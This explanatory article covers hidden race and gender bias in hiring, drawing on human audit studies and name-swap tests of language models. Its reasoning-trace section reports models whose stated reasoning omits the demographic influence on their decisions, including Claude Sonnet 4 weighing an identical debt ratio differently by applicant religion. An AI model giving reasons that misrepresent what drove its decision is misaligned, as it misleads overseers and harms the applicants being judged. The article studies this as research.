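# Unmentioned race and gender bias in hiring decisions by people and by language models

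## How researchers detect a demographic influence that nobody mentions

Hiring bias is unacknowledged when race, sex or a similar trait measurably affects who gets selected, but the stated reasons for the decision do not mention that trait. Social scientists have run experiments on hiring discrimination by employers for about half a century. More recently, researchers have applied similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because recruitment platforms now use these models to screen and summarise applications.

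In the basic experiment, an assessor judges the same résumé under two different names. Suppose an assessor reads a network engineer's résumé headed "Anne Schmidt", recommends an interview, and explains that eight years of relevant experience outweigh a thin record of leadership. The assessor later reads the same résumé headed "Keisha Robinson", recommends rejection, and explains that the thin record of leadership outweighs the experience. Neither explanation mentions race. Researchers can measure separately whether the name changed the decision and whether the explanation acknowledges the name. An assessor may favour one group and say so openly, or may leave race out of an explanation because it played no part in the decision.

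### Changing the name and nothing else

Researchers can rarely tell from records of actual hiring whether a trait affected the decision. Employers see things about applicants that are missing from a researcher's data, as Bertrand and Duflo explain in *Field Experiments on Discrimination* (2016). If those things differ on average between groups, a statistical analysis can show a racial difference even where the employer never considered race. The same problem affects findings of adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower selection rate for one group in real outcomes, whatever the cause. A US regulatory rule of thumb flags a group whose selection rate is four-fifths or less of another group's, but the groups may differ in their qualifications, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

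To detect bias that nobody mentions, experimenters keep the qualifications fixed and vary the applicant's apparent race or sex. In a name swap, they give a decision-maker the same résumé under two names that signal different races or sexes. In a correspondence audit, they send employers matched written applications that differ only in a marker such as the name, and count the replies. The best known is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago. In an in-person audit, trained testers with matched credentials apply for real jobs face to face. Written applications allow tighter control, since no two people match in everything an employer might notice, but testers can record how the employer treated them and what the employer said.

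The method carries over to language models with little change. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other indications. They then asked the models to identify the race and sex of each fictitious applicant, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the models had not recognized race or sex from the names. Even a sound name swap tests only the influence of what the researcher changed. A college or club on the résumé can also signal race, but the test can't detect its influence because it stays the same in both versions.

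### Reasons and reasoning traces

A stated reason is the explanation a person or model gives for a decision, either before or after making it. With language models, researchers mostly study the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer.

A language model produces text in small pieces. At each step it computes which pieces are likely to come next, given all the text so far, and a program picks one, often with some randomness. If the instructions ask for reasoning before a decision, the model generates some sentences about the candidate and then a "yes" or "no". Both those sentences and the name at the top of the résumé are part of the input to the decision, so both can affect it. The name can also affect the decision indirectly, by changing which strengths and weaknesses appear prominently in the reasoning. Because the reasoning may not list everything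 that affected the decision, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, treat it as another output to examine, not as a record of the computation.

The mention rate is the share of stated reasons or reasoning traces that name the demographic marker as a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues count a trace that dismisses a detail from the application as irrelevant, but not one that merely repeats the detail. This rule is generous because it treats the model as open about the detail even when the dismissal is false.

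### The selection gap

The selection gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of callbacks, interviews or acceptances, in percentage points. For a name swap with names A and B:

selection gap = P(accept | name A) − P(accept | name B)

There is a second way to write this. Call two versions of one résumé a discordant pair if they receive opposite decisions. Résumés that succeed under both names add the same amount to both probabilities, so they cancel in the subtraction, and what remains is:

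selection gap = share of résumés accepted only under A − share accepted only under B

The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) gives the same identity for pairs of testers who inquire about a home, and calls the result the net measure. An invented example shows it at work. An assessor judges 1,000 résumés under each name:

| | Accepted under B | Rejected under B | Total |
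|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted under A** | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| **Rejected under A** | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| **Total** | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rates are 40% for A and 32% for B, a gap of 8 points. The discordant pairs give the same gap, because the assessor favoured A on 13% of résumés and B on 5%. A negative gap would mean that the assessor favoured B overall.

The usual statistical test also uses the discordant pairs. If the name made no difference, the 180 pairs should split about 90 to 90, as coin tosses would. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 130 to 50 far less than once in a million tries.

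### Decisions that flip anyway

Suppose the researcher now runs the same 1,000 résumés again with the name unchanged, and about 50 decisions flip from yes to no and 50 from no to yes. These flips cancel out, so the selection gap stays at about 8 points. But any single discordant pair is now weaker evidence that the name changed the decision, because the assessor's inconsistency alone would produce around 100 of the 180 discordant pairs.

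Rewording a prompt can change many of a model's answers even when the demographic details stay the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and switched the patient's sex, which changed 14.9% of the answers. When they instead reworded one sentence and kept the patient's sex the same, 14.1% changed, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The first figure alone would have suggested that the model was highly sensitive to sex, which the comparison does not support.

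Flip counts can also understate an influence. In another test, Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's sex flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. Yet changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the model's leaning towards "professor", by about half a unit on the log-odds scale, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer. The shift was seldom large enough to change the answer.

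Researchers must judge what to compare the effect of a demographic change against. Rerunning an identical prompt is the most lenient choice, since it captures only the randomness in generation. In a re-analysis of a medical benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that the effect of changing patients' sex or writing style exceeded rerun noise in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of rewording. For names, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes a more natural control, which is to replace one white woman's name with another white woman's. If that changes the results as much as replacing a white name with a Black one, race is a poor explanation for the effect.

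Random variation is also concentrated in particular cases. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write résumé summaries and looked for cases where the evaluative wording shifted unusually far after the name was changed. Between 72% and 88% of those cases also shifted by a large amount when the name stayed the same. The most dramatic before-and-after example in a dataset is therefore likely to be a case where the wording varies widely even without a name change.

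Researchers cannot repeat a test on an employer, who would notice the same résumé arriving twice. The nearest human equivalent comes from housing. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, a national study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, included a pilot in which three testers, two of them of the same race, asked about the same advertised home. In the preliminary rental results for Black and white testers, same-race pairs got different outcomes on whether the home was available in 15.5% of visits to the agent. White testers did better than their Black counterparts in 9.9% of tests, and Black testers did better in 5.6%. These figures are rough because they come from only about 70 tests, but they show how much unequal treatment can arise without any difference in race. The gross measure, which counts only the tests that favour white testers, includes all of this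 randomness. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) reports that in home-sales tests of how many units an agent offered or showed, the gross measure often exceeded the net measure by 30 to 40 percentage points.

The net measure treats every case that favours the minority tester as noise, but some may reflect a real preference. In the same HUD pilot, agents invited the Black tester but not the white one to fill out an application in 29.6% of rental tests, while same-race testers differed in only 9.9%. Opposing preferences cancel out in a selection gap, so a gap of zero does not prove that race never mattered.

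### What silence shows in one case and in many

In the invented example, a single discordant pair reveals little when neither trace mentions the name. The name may have influenced the decision without being mentioned, or it may have had no influence. Across all 180 pairs, however, chance does not explain a surplus of 80 decisions in favour of A. If none of the 360 traces names race as a factor, then some of them omitted an influence, although nobody can tell which ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, likewise found no mention of demographic factors across 63 flipped decisions.

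Suppose, for simplicity, that the name settled 80 of the 180 discordant pairs and chance settled the other 100. An assessor who mentioned race whenever it decided the outcome, and only then, would mention it in 44% of the pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues call a bias "unverbalized" when the discordant pairs split unevenly to a statistically significant degree and the model cites the trait as a justification in no more than a set share of them, 30% in their experiments. With a noisier model and a smaller gap, even a fully candid assessor could mention race in less than 30% of the pairs. A middling mention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rerun figures, but a rate close to zero alongside a clear gap is much less ambiguous.

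It is even harder to tell whether an individual employer discriminates, because each one provides so few decisions to study. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) estimates that sending ten applications to each job would correctly identify 7–10% of the employers who discriminate, while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of those who do not.

### Four meanings of "unacknowledged"

A mention rate of zero does not reveal why the reasons are silent. At least four different situations produce it.

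An assessor may know that race or sex affected a decision and deliberately conceal it. Anti-discrimination law gives employers an obvious reason to do so, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the search for illicit motives as perhaps the central preoccupation of people who study discrimination. Some employers may conceal the influence even though they feel no hostility. They treat group membership as a clue to productivity, which economists call statistical discrimination, and may think the inference sensible but still prefer not to write it down.

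People may also fail to mention a bias because they are unaware of it. Bertrand and Duflo review psychological research on biases that operate without intention and sometimes against a person's declared views. These biases are more likely to affect behaviour when the situation is ambiguous, time is short or attention is low, as is often the case when sorting a pile of résumés. Someone influenced in this way can give a sincere but wrong account of their decision. For language models, lying is much harder to distinguish from not knowing using the trace alone. Arcuschin and colleagues do not try to distinguish them, arguing that the omission undermines monitoring whether or not it is deliberate.

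Race or gender may go unmentioned because nobody asked for reasons. An employer who ignores an application usually gives none, so a correspondence audit can establish bias but provides no stated reasons to compare it with. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" also gives no reasons. Instructions can rule the subject out too. Nghiem and colleagues told their models to keep sensitive attributes out of the summaries, so the omission of the applicant's first name from 99.6% of them shows that the models followed instructions.

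Finally, the trait can change how much weight an evaluator gives to legitimate qualifications. Bertrand and Duflo, citing work by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, imagine an employer who unconsciously senses danger on seeing a Black name and then gives docility more weight than the job warrants. This employer would cite docility as the reason, and it did enter into the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues show a model behaving similarly on two loan applications that differed by one sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one trace and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, although the ratio was identical. Asking for a more honest explanation might not help, because each explanation cites a relevant fact. The influence can be detected only by comparing the two explanations and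 seeing that the same fact was weighed differently.

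## Résumé experiments with real employers

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) report sending 4,870 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. Employers had to infer race from the names, so the two economists searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the person's race, and they dropped names that people did not readily associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people do not perceive them that way. Nine first names remained for each combination of race and sex. To strengthen the signal, the economists gave white applicants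 surnames such as Baker and Walsh, and Black applicants surnames such as Jackson and Washington.

The researchers started from real résumés that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers on each résumé with ones from the other city. Before assigning any names, they sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group, and added qualifications such as a certificate, a foreign language or volunteering to the stronger ones.

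The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair. Employers who wanted an interview usually left a voicemail, which the researchers matched to the résumé.

Each employer saw four different résumés, rather than the same résumé under different names, so an employer who called only the white-named applicants may have preferred their résumés. But because the names were assigned to résumés at random, differences between the résumés even out over thousands of applications.

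Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and résumés with Black names 6.45%, a selection gap of 3.2 percentage points. A white applicant would need to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and a Black applicant about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. The relative gap was 49% in Chicago and 50% in Boston.

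About 88% of employers treated the white and Black applicants equally, nearly always by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants, so the evidence of discrimination comes from roughly one advertisement in eight.

### What better credentials gained each group

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured résumé quality in two ways. First, they sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones themselves. Second, they used a random third of the résumés to estimate which characteristics predicted a callback, then split the rest at the median predicted callback rate.

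| Callback rate | Lower quality | Higher quality | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White names, researchers' sorting** | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 |
| **Black names, researchers' sorting** | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 |
| **White names, predicted quality** | 7.18% | 13.60% | 6.42 |
| **Black names, predicted quality** | 5.37% | 8.60% | 3.23 |

On both measures, a better résumé helped white applicants more, so the racial gap was wider among well-qualified applicants. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. If credentials helped both groups equally, a difference in gains as large as the one between 2.29 and 0.51 points would still arise by chance about one time in four with this many résumés. For the predicted measure, the chance is about one in ten.

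If the pattern is real, it is hard to explain with the standard economic theories. An employer who uses race to guess at missing information should learn more from a Black applicant's credentials than from a white applicant's, and respond to them more strongly. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers facing a large pile of résumés may stop reading when they see a Black name, though they did not observe anyone doing this. An employer who did this would not have weighed the applicant's experience, so if the employer later said the experience was too thin, that would not be the real reason for the rejection.

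### Differences between large companies

Four résumés are too few to judge any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, addressed this by applying repeatedly to the same companies. They chose 108 large companies that recruit through their own websites and aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. They planned to send each job eight applications in four pairs, with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name in each pair. In total they sent 83,643 applications.

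Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. After adjusting for other details on the applications, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. The corresponding figure in Boston and Chicago was 50%. The two gaps are much closer in percentage points, and much of the relative difference arises because these employers contacted applicants about three times as often.

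The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one of the 23. These companies were disproportionately in the car trade, general merchandise and restaurants.

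A company can have an overall gap even if only some of its branches discriminate. The researchers could establish only that at least 7% of all the jobs in the experiment, and at least 20% of those at the 23 companies, involved discrimination against Black names. The gaps were much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which may mean that recruitment procedures matter. Screening software seems an unlikely cause of the differences between companies, since the gaps varied little among the outside vendors whose software runs the hiring websites.

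### Pooled results for race

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 24 US field experiments conducted since 1989. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos. The gap for African Americans did not change over 25 years, while the gap for Latinos may have narrowed somewhat. Adjusting for the applicants' education and sex, the type of job, the study method and the local labour market made little difference.

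Worldwide, applicants from racial and ethnic minorities receive about 29% fewer positive responses than majority applicants, according to *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, an IZA World of Labor overview of meta-analyses. The American figure is close to this, because if white applicants get 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, Black applicants get about 26% fewer than white applicants. The global penalty varies widely by group, from 41% for applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent to close to zero for Hispanic applicants, who were studied mostly in US experiments. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) compared 97 field experiments and found the most discrimination in France, followed by Sweden.

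Discrimination may also vary with the state of the economy. In *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, Lippens (2025) reanalysed 283 correspondence audits covering more than 1.4 million applications and many kinds of discrimination. In Western Europe, employers discriminated more against racial and ethnic minorities when unemployment was high, perhaps because a good applicant they turn away is easier to replace when many others are available. Lippens found no such pattern for racial minorities in North America.

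Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, pooled audits of employers and landlords published between 2000 and 2024. The racial gap in positive responses was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting. They also found that less precise studies of race, which usually have smaller samples, tend to report more discrimination, as one would expect if small studies that find little are less likely to be published. The published average is therefore probably somewhat too high. After they corrected for this, discrimination remained clear, but the difference between hiring and renting shrank to about 7%.

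### Pooled results for gender

Field experiments have produced much less consistent results for sex than for race. In *Getting a Foot in the Door*, Park and Oh (2025) combined 37 US audits from 1990 to 2022, covering 243,202 applications. They found no statistically significant gender gap overall, but the extent of discrimination varied by type of occupation.

IZA World of Labor reports international evidence that employers have typically favoured men for male-dominated jobs, such as carpenter or truck driver, and women for female-dominated ones, such as nurse.

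Before 2009, employers on average penalised women, but the penalty has since disappeared and may have slightly reversed. In the more recent experiments, employers preferred women for female-dominated and gender-balanced jobs, and no longer discriminated significantly against them in male-dominated ones. Lippens describes a larger change in male-typed jobs. Citing a 2023 meta-analysis in which Schaerer and colleagues pooled 44 years of field experiments, Lippens reports that discrimination against men grew in both mixed and male-typed jobs after the global financial crisis.

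In the experiment on large US companies, employers contacted men and women equally often on average, because some companies' preference for men offset others' preference for women. Kline and colleagues estimate that the gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, compared with 1.9 for the racial gap. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. The researchers could confidently identify only one company as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women, partly because fewer companies seem to discriminate by sex than by race.

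### Names and social class

A name can suggest class as well as race. An employer who reads "Latoya" may picture someone from a poor family and react to the poverty. If so, the experiments would measure class prejudice rather than racial discrimination.

Bertrand and Mullainathan took this objection seriously because their own choice of names gave it some basis. In the Massachusetts birth records, 91.7% of white girls with one of the experiment's names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 83.9% of all white girls. Black children with the experiment's names were less likely than Black children overall to have mothers who had finished high school, though the difference was slight for boys.

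They therefore compared names within each race and sex. Babies named Kenya or Jamal had better educated mothers than babies named Latonya or Leroy, so if employers cared about class, Kenya and Jamal should have received more callbacks. Across all the names, however, having a better educated mother was weakly associated with fewer callbacks in each of the four groups. This is modest evidence, since each group had only nine names and each male name appeared on about 70 résumés. They also compared addresses. If employers assumed that Black applicants were poor, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than it helped white ones. Applicants from better-off neighbourhoods did get more callbacks, but the benefit was no larger for Black applicants.

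Kline and colleagues ran a stronger test in the larger experiment, with 19 first names per group and about 1,100 applications per name. They found no detectable difference in contact rates among names of the same race and sex.

These comparisons cannot rule out that employers assume everyone with a Black-sounding name comes from a poor background. But an employer who assumes this is still using race as a clue to class, and treating identical résumés differently because of it. Direct tests also suggest that class matters less to employers than to landlords. Devos and colleagues found that discrimination against applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds was about 43% greater in renting than in hiring. Class alone is therefore unlikely to explain a racial gap that is larger in hiring than in renting.

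The experiments measure only how employers treat people with distinctively Black names, which many Black applicants do not have. Some employers may also overlook the name or fail to connect it with race, which would make the measured gap too small.

### Unequal spread in unobserved quality

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman also objected that researchers can match what is on a résumé, but employers care about qualities it leaves out, such as reliability. Callback rates can differ if employers believe that one group varies more in these qualities, even if they believe both groups are equally good on average.

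A simple model shows why. Let *q* be the quality visible on the résumé, *b* the bar an applicant must clear, and σ the spread of the unseen qualities in the applicant's group. If those qualities follow a bell curve centred on zero, then:

chance of clearing the bar = Φ((q − b) / σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. Suppose the bar is two units above the visible quality. About 2.3% of applicants clear it in a group with a spread of 1, compared with 5.5% in a group with a spread of 1.25, because a more varied group has more exceptional members. If the bar is instead one unit below the visible quality, 84% of the first group clear it but only 79% of the more varied group do. The resulting error can therefore exaggerate or hide discrimination, depending on how selective employers are.

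In 2012 the economist David Neumark proposed a correction that requires résumés of varying quality. The spread of unobserved qualities within a group, σ, affects both the group's callback rate and how strongly credentials change that rate. If employers value a given credential equally in both groups, a weaker response to credentials in one group indicates a wider spread in that group. Researchers can use these responses to estimate the ratio of the two spreads and remove its effect from the callback gap.

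The Boston and Chicago figures allow a rough version of this calculation. On the scale inside Φ, the gain from lower to higher predicted quality is about 0.36 for white names and 0.24 for Black names, which implies a spread about 1.5 times as wide for Black applicants. Employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so the bar was high and a wider spread should have helped Black applicants. On these assumptions, the raw gap understates the penalty for a Black name, which is more than four times as large after correction.

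The exact multiple is not very reliable. It depends on the difference in gains between the races, which could be due to chance, and on the assumption that employers value the same credentials equally regardless of race. If some employers stopped reading at a Black name, their weak response to Black applicants' credentials was itself discrimination and can't be used to estimate spread. The calculation does show that a wider spread among Black applicants would not explain the gap in this experiment.

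The objection concerns why employers respond to the name and how large the penalty is. If an employer responds differently to identical résumés because they believe one racial group varies more than another, race is still affecting the decision.

### A reply or silence

Correspondence audits cover only the first stage of hiring. They do not show who would have received an offer or at what wage, although Kline and colleagues cite evidence that unequal callbacks predict later hiring decisions.

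The more serious limitation for studying unacknowledged bias is that employers don't state their reasons. Even a callback typically contains only an applicant's name, a company name and a number to ring. *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* notes that the experiments have been very successful at demonstrating discrimination but less successful at finding employers' reasons for it. Kline and colleagues therefore set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated".

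In the Boston and Chicago data, 29% of the job advertisements claimed that the employer was an "Equal Opportunity Employer". Bertrand and Mullainathan found no smaller racial gap among these employers than among the rest. The claim is the closest thing in the data to a stated position, but it is a general promise, often perhaps a standard formula, and does not explain any particular decision. If asked, an employer who ignored Lakisha Washington's résumé might have cited her experience, admitted to a preference for white staff, or had no memory of the résumé. Researchers have to speak to employers to find out what they say, as researchers later did in Milwaukee and New York.

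## What employers in New York and Milwaukee said and what they did

In 2004, trained testers applied in person for entry-level jobs across New York City and wrote down what employers told them. *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (Pager, Western and Bonikowski, 2009) reports the results for 340 jobs drawn at random from newspaper and online advertisements, including restaurant, shop, warehouse and delivery work. A white, a Latino and a Black tester applied for each job within 24 hours of one another, in random order.

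The researchers chose ten testers, all men aged 22 to 26, from more than 300 candidates and matched them on verbal skills, manner and looks. Most were college-educated, but all posed as high school graduates with steady experience in entry-level work. The Latino testers were US citizens of Puerto Rican descent who spoke unaccented English. Testers from all three groups used each résumé, so no group benefited from a better one.

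The researchers ran the experiment with two teams of testers. Nobody on the first team had a criminal record. On the second, the white tester told employers who asked that he had recently left prison after serving 18 months for a drug felony, while the Latino and Black testers had clean records. A job offer or a callback counted as a positive response.

| Positive responses | White tester | Latino tester | Black tester |
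|---|---|---|---|
| **No tester has a record (171 employers)** | 31.0% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
| **Only the white tester has a record (169 employers)** | 17.2% | 15.4% | 13.0% |

On the team where every tester had a clean record, the white tester did about twice as well as the Black tester. The gap between the white and Latino testers was not statistically significant for this team alone, but it was when the researchers pooled both teams. On the second team, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so a white man just out of prison did about as well as a Black man with no record.

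On the first team, employers responded positively to only the white tester in 28 cases and to only the Black tester in one, a split far too uneven to be explained by inconsistency alone. On the second team the split was 19 to 12, so any single case from that team is much weaker evidence about race.

### The reasons testers heard

Few employers showed any hostility, and the testers rarely noticed signs of prejudice. Pager and colleagues found the differences by comparing the testers' notes. At least half of the employers' decisions involved little or no personal contact, so the testers had nothing to record. In the remaining cases, the researchers found three patterns, which sometimes overlapped.

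Some employers excluded the Black tester immediately, with hardly any discussion. Across both teams, employers favoured the white tester over the Black one in 47 cases, and the researchers directly observed this kind of exclusion in 5 of them. At a warehouse, a woman collected the testers' applications, told them there were no interviews that day, and then called them back from the bus stop. She told Zuri, who was Black, that she "needed to speak to these two" and that he could go. She then asked the white and Latino testers to start work that afternoon. According to the white tester, she had told the other applicants that the two men needed to sign something, and seemed anxious to keep anyone from learning that she was hiring them.

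Other employers gave excuses that sounded ordinary. A clothing shop told the Black and Latino testers that the job was already filled, then told the white tester, who applied last, to start the next morning. An electronics shop told the Black tester it had to check his references before interviewing him. It never called them, and it interviewed the other two testers on the spot.

Employers also applied different standards to the same qualifications. The researchers found 11 episodes in which a lack of skill or experience seemed to count more heavily against minority applicants. In the clearest one, three testers applied for a sales job, and none had direct experience. The employer handed Joe, the Black tester, his résumé back and told him he needed a couple of years' experience. Josue, the Latino tester, heard that the employer was a little worried he would not be able to do the work. The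 employer was bluntest with Kevin, the white tester, telling him, "There is absolutely nothing here that qualifies you for this position." The employer then offered the job to Kevin and Josue.

Joe did lack the experience, so the reason he heard was true. From his interview alone, he would have had no reason to suspect anything else. But the employer hired the other two, who also lacked the experience, so that cannot fully explain why the employer rejected Joe.

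Employers also judged equivalent experience differently from one applicant to another. Joe told a moving company that he had worked as a stockperson at a moving truck company, and it turned him away, saying it wanted someone with moving experience. It gave Josue a similar answer. The white tester presented equivalent experience, and the employer told him that his time at a storage company had "a little to do with moving" and asked him to come in the next day.

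The third pattern was steering, in which an employer suggested a different job from the one the tester had asked about. Excluding cases where the employer steered the whole team the same way, the researchers counted 23 moves to better or lesser jobs. Employers steered Black testers to lesser jobs nine times and Latino testers five times, typically from serving customers to manual work such as stocking shelves or clearing tables. They steered a white tester to a lesser job only once, and he was presenting a criminal record. They steered white testers to better jobs six times, Latino testers twice and Black testers never. One employer invited a white tester with no construction experience to be his company's supervisor.

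Some of these employers also gave reasons that their later actions contradicted. A Japanese restaurant told Joe that it had no jobs for waiters and that the advertisement must have been a mistake, so he applied to clear tables instead. Later that day it hired Kevin as a waiter on the spot. The main results do not reflect this part of the unequal treatment, because many offers of lesser jobs count as positive responses.

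### How much the field notes can support

The testers knew the study's purpose, and they phoned their teammates during the fieldwork to prepare for unusual interviews. A tester who expected discrimination might have remembered a conversation selectively or taken an innocent remark as a brush-off. In the sales episode, however, the white tester recorded the harshest remark, which one would not expect if the notes were slanted to make the employer look biased against Joe. The job offers are also much less open to interpretation than the tone of an interview.

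A Black tester who expected poor treatment might also seem nervous or withdrawn, which could affect the employer's response. Pager and colleagues reply that personal contact appeared to weaken the effect of race. When all three testers had substantial contact with the employer, the white tester's success rate was 1.8 times the Black tester's. When none of them did, employers responded positively to 10.9% of the white testers and none of the Black testers.

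This reply depends on comparing ratios. In percentage points, the gap was about 11 without personal contact and 23 with it, so the figures do not rule out some influence from the testers' manner. But their manner is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which remained when the researchers dropped each tester in turn. In written audits, which involve no face-to-face contact, employers also favour white applicants.

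Individual episodes may have innocent explanations, such as a job opening up between two visits or an employer being busy when one tester arrived. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that random events would not favour the white tester so consistently. That argument holds for the first team's results as a whole, but it can't rule out chance at any particular shop. The researchers also interpreted the notes after the fact, and their count of 11 includes only shifts in standards that hurt minority applicants. They call this part of the study descriptive, not a formal test of causes.

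The notes also give only limited evidence of what employers believed. A remark to a rejected applicant may be a polite excuse. The warehouse employer seems to have deliberately concealed her decision, but the sales employer may have sincerely thought that Joe was too inexperienced. The testers could not ask employers for their reasons without revealing the experiment.

### A willing answer on the telephone

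An earlier study in Milwaukee first tested employers in secret, then approached them openly. *The mark of a criminal record* describes the secret test, in which pairs of testers applied to 350 employers for jobs that required no experience and no education beyond high school. A white pair visited 150 employers and a Black pair visited the other 200. In each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one man a criminal record for a drug felony.

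Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All*, a reanalysis of the Milwaukee data, give the callback rates:

| Callbacks | No criminal record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| **White testers** | 34% | 17% |
| **Black testers** | 14% | 5% |

In Milwaukee, a white man with a criminal record did slightly better than a Black man without one. The racial comparison is less direct than in New York, because the white and Black pairs applied to different employers.

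Several months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers, and 177 of them completed a survey. The interviewers described a 23-year-old called Chad, who had served 12 months in prison for a drug felony and had been released the month before. Chad had good references and interacted well with people. They described him as the same race as the testers who had visited that employer, and asked how likely the employer would be to hire him for an entry-level job.

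In *Walking the Talk?* (2005), Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' survey answers with their callbacks. About 62% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad, a hypothetical applicant with a criminal record, and Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* reports that more than 60% said they were willing to hire him regardless of his race. In the audit, employers had called back 17% of the white testers with a record and 5% of the Black testers with one. Pager concluded that the results "cast strong doubt on the accuracy of survey data" about applicants' relative chances of being hired.

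### Why the answers and the callbacks differed

Much of the drop from 62% to 17% or 5% may come from the difference between being willing to hire someone and deciding to call them. An employer can be willing to hire many people but call only a few. Even the testers without a record received callbacks only 23% of the time overall, so a callback rate below 62% for men with a record does not show that the employers' answers were insincere. Each employer in the audit could also choose a similar applicant with no record.

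Pager and Quillian argued that it was fair to count "somewhat likely" as willing, because employers may call back applicants they only mildly approve of. Brauer and colleagues reply that employers might call only the applicants they are very likely to hire. If only "very likely" counts, the share of employers counted as willing falls from 62% to 14% among the 156 with usable data from both studies. The apparent gap between what employers said and what they did therefore depends heavily on how researchers interpret "somewhat likely."

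Competition from other applicants does not explain the racial difference as easily. Employers said they were about as willing to hire Chad when he was Black as when he was white, but white testers with a criminal record received more than three times as many callbacks as Black testers with one. Some employers may have given the answer they thought respectable, while others may have answered sincerely because the survey told them more about Chad than a brief application would. Pager and colleagues cite psychological research showing that clear personal information can quickly override a stereotype. An employer could therefore favor a personable Black man with good references when he was described over the telephone, and still pass over a similar man's application when busy.

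The callback rates come from all 350 employers, but only about half of them answered the survey. The survey was meant for the person in charge of hiring, but it came several months after the tester applied and may have reached someone who had never dealt with the application. If so, a mismatch between an employer's survey answer and its callback decision might reflect two people's views rather than one person's inconsistency.

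### Eleven callbacks

Pager and Quillian also found almost no relationship between whether employers said they were willing to hire Chad and whether they had called back the tester with a record. Of the 96 willing employers, 7 had called him back (7.3%), compared with 4 of the 60 unwilling ones (6.7%). Other researchers have often cited this result as evidence that surveys are a poor guide to behaviour.

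With only 11 callbacks, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Brauer and colleagues calculated that if the true rates were about 11 callbacks from every 96 willing employers and 2 from every 60 unwilling ones, which they consider a strong relationship, the standard test would detect it in only 37% of studies this size.

They then estimated that willing employers' callback rate could plausibly have been as much as 8 percentage points higher than other employers', or as much as 9 points lower. The probability that willing employers called more often was 52% with Pager and Quillian's grouping of the answers, and 76% to 81% with three other groupings. One of those three compared the employers who said "very likely" with all the others, but only 2 of the 22 "very likely" employers had called the tester, so one callback more or less would noticeably change the result.

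Brauer and colleagues think employers who say they are very likely to hire someone with a criminal record probably do call such applicants more often. They base this partly on earlier research into attitudes and behaviour, and warn against strong claims from the Milwaukee data. Those data therefore do not establish that employers' answers were unrelated to their conduct. The reanalysis does not change the racial gap in callbacks, which comes from the full audit and not from these 11 cases.

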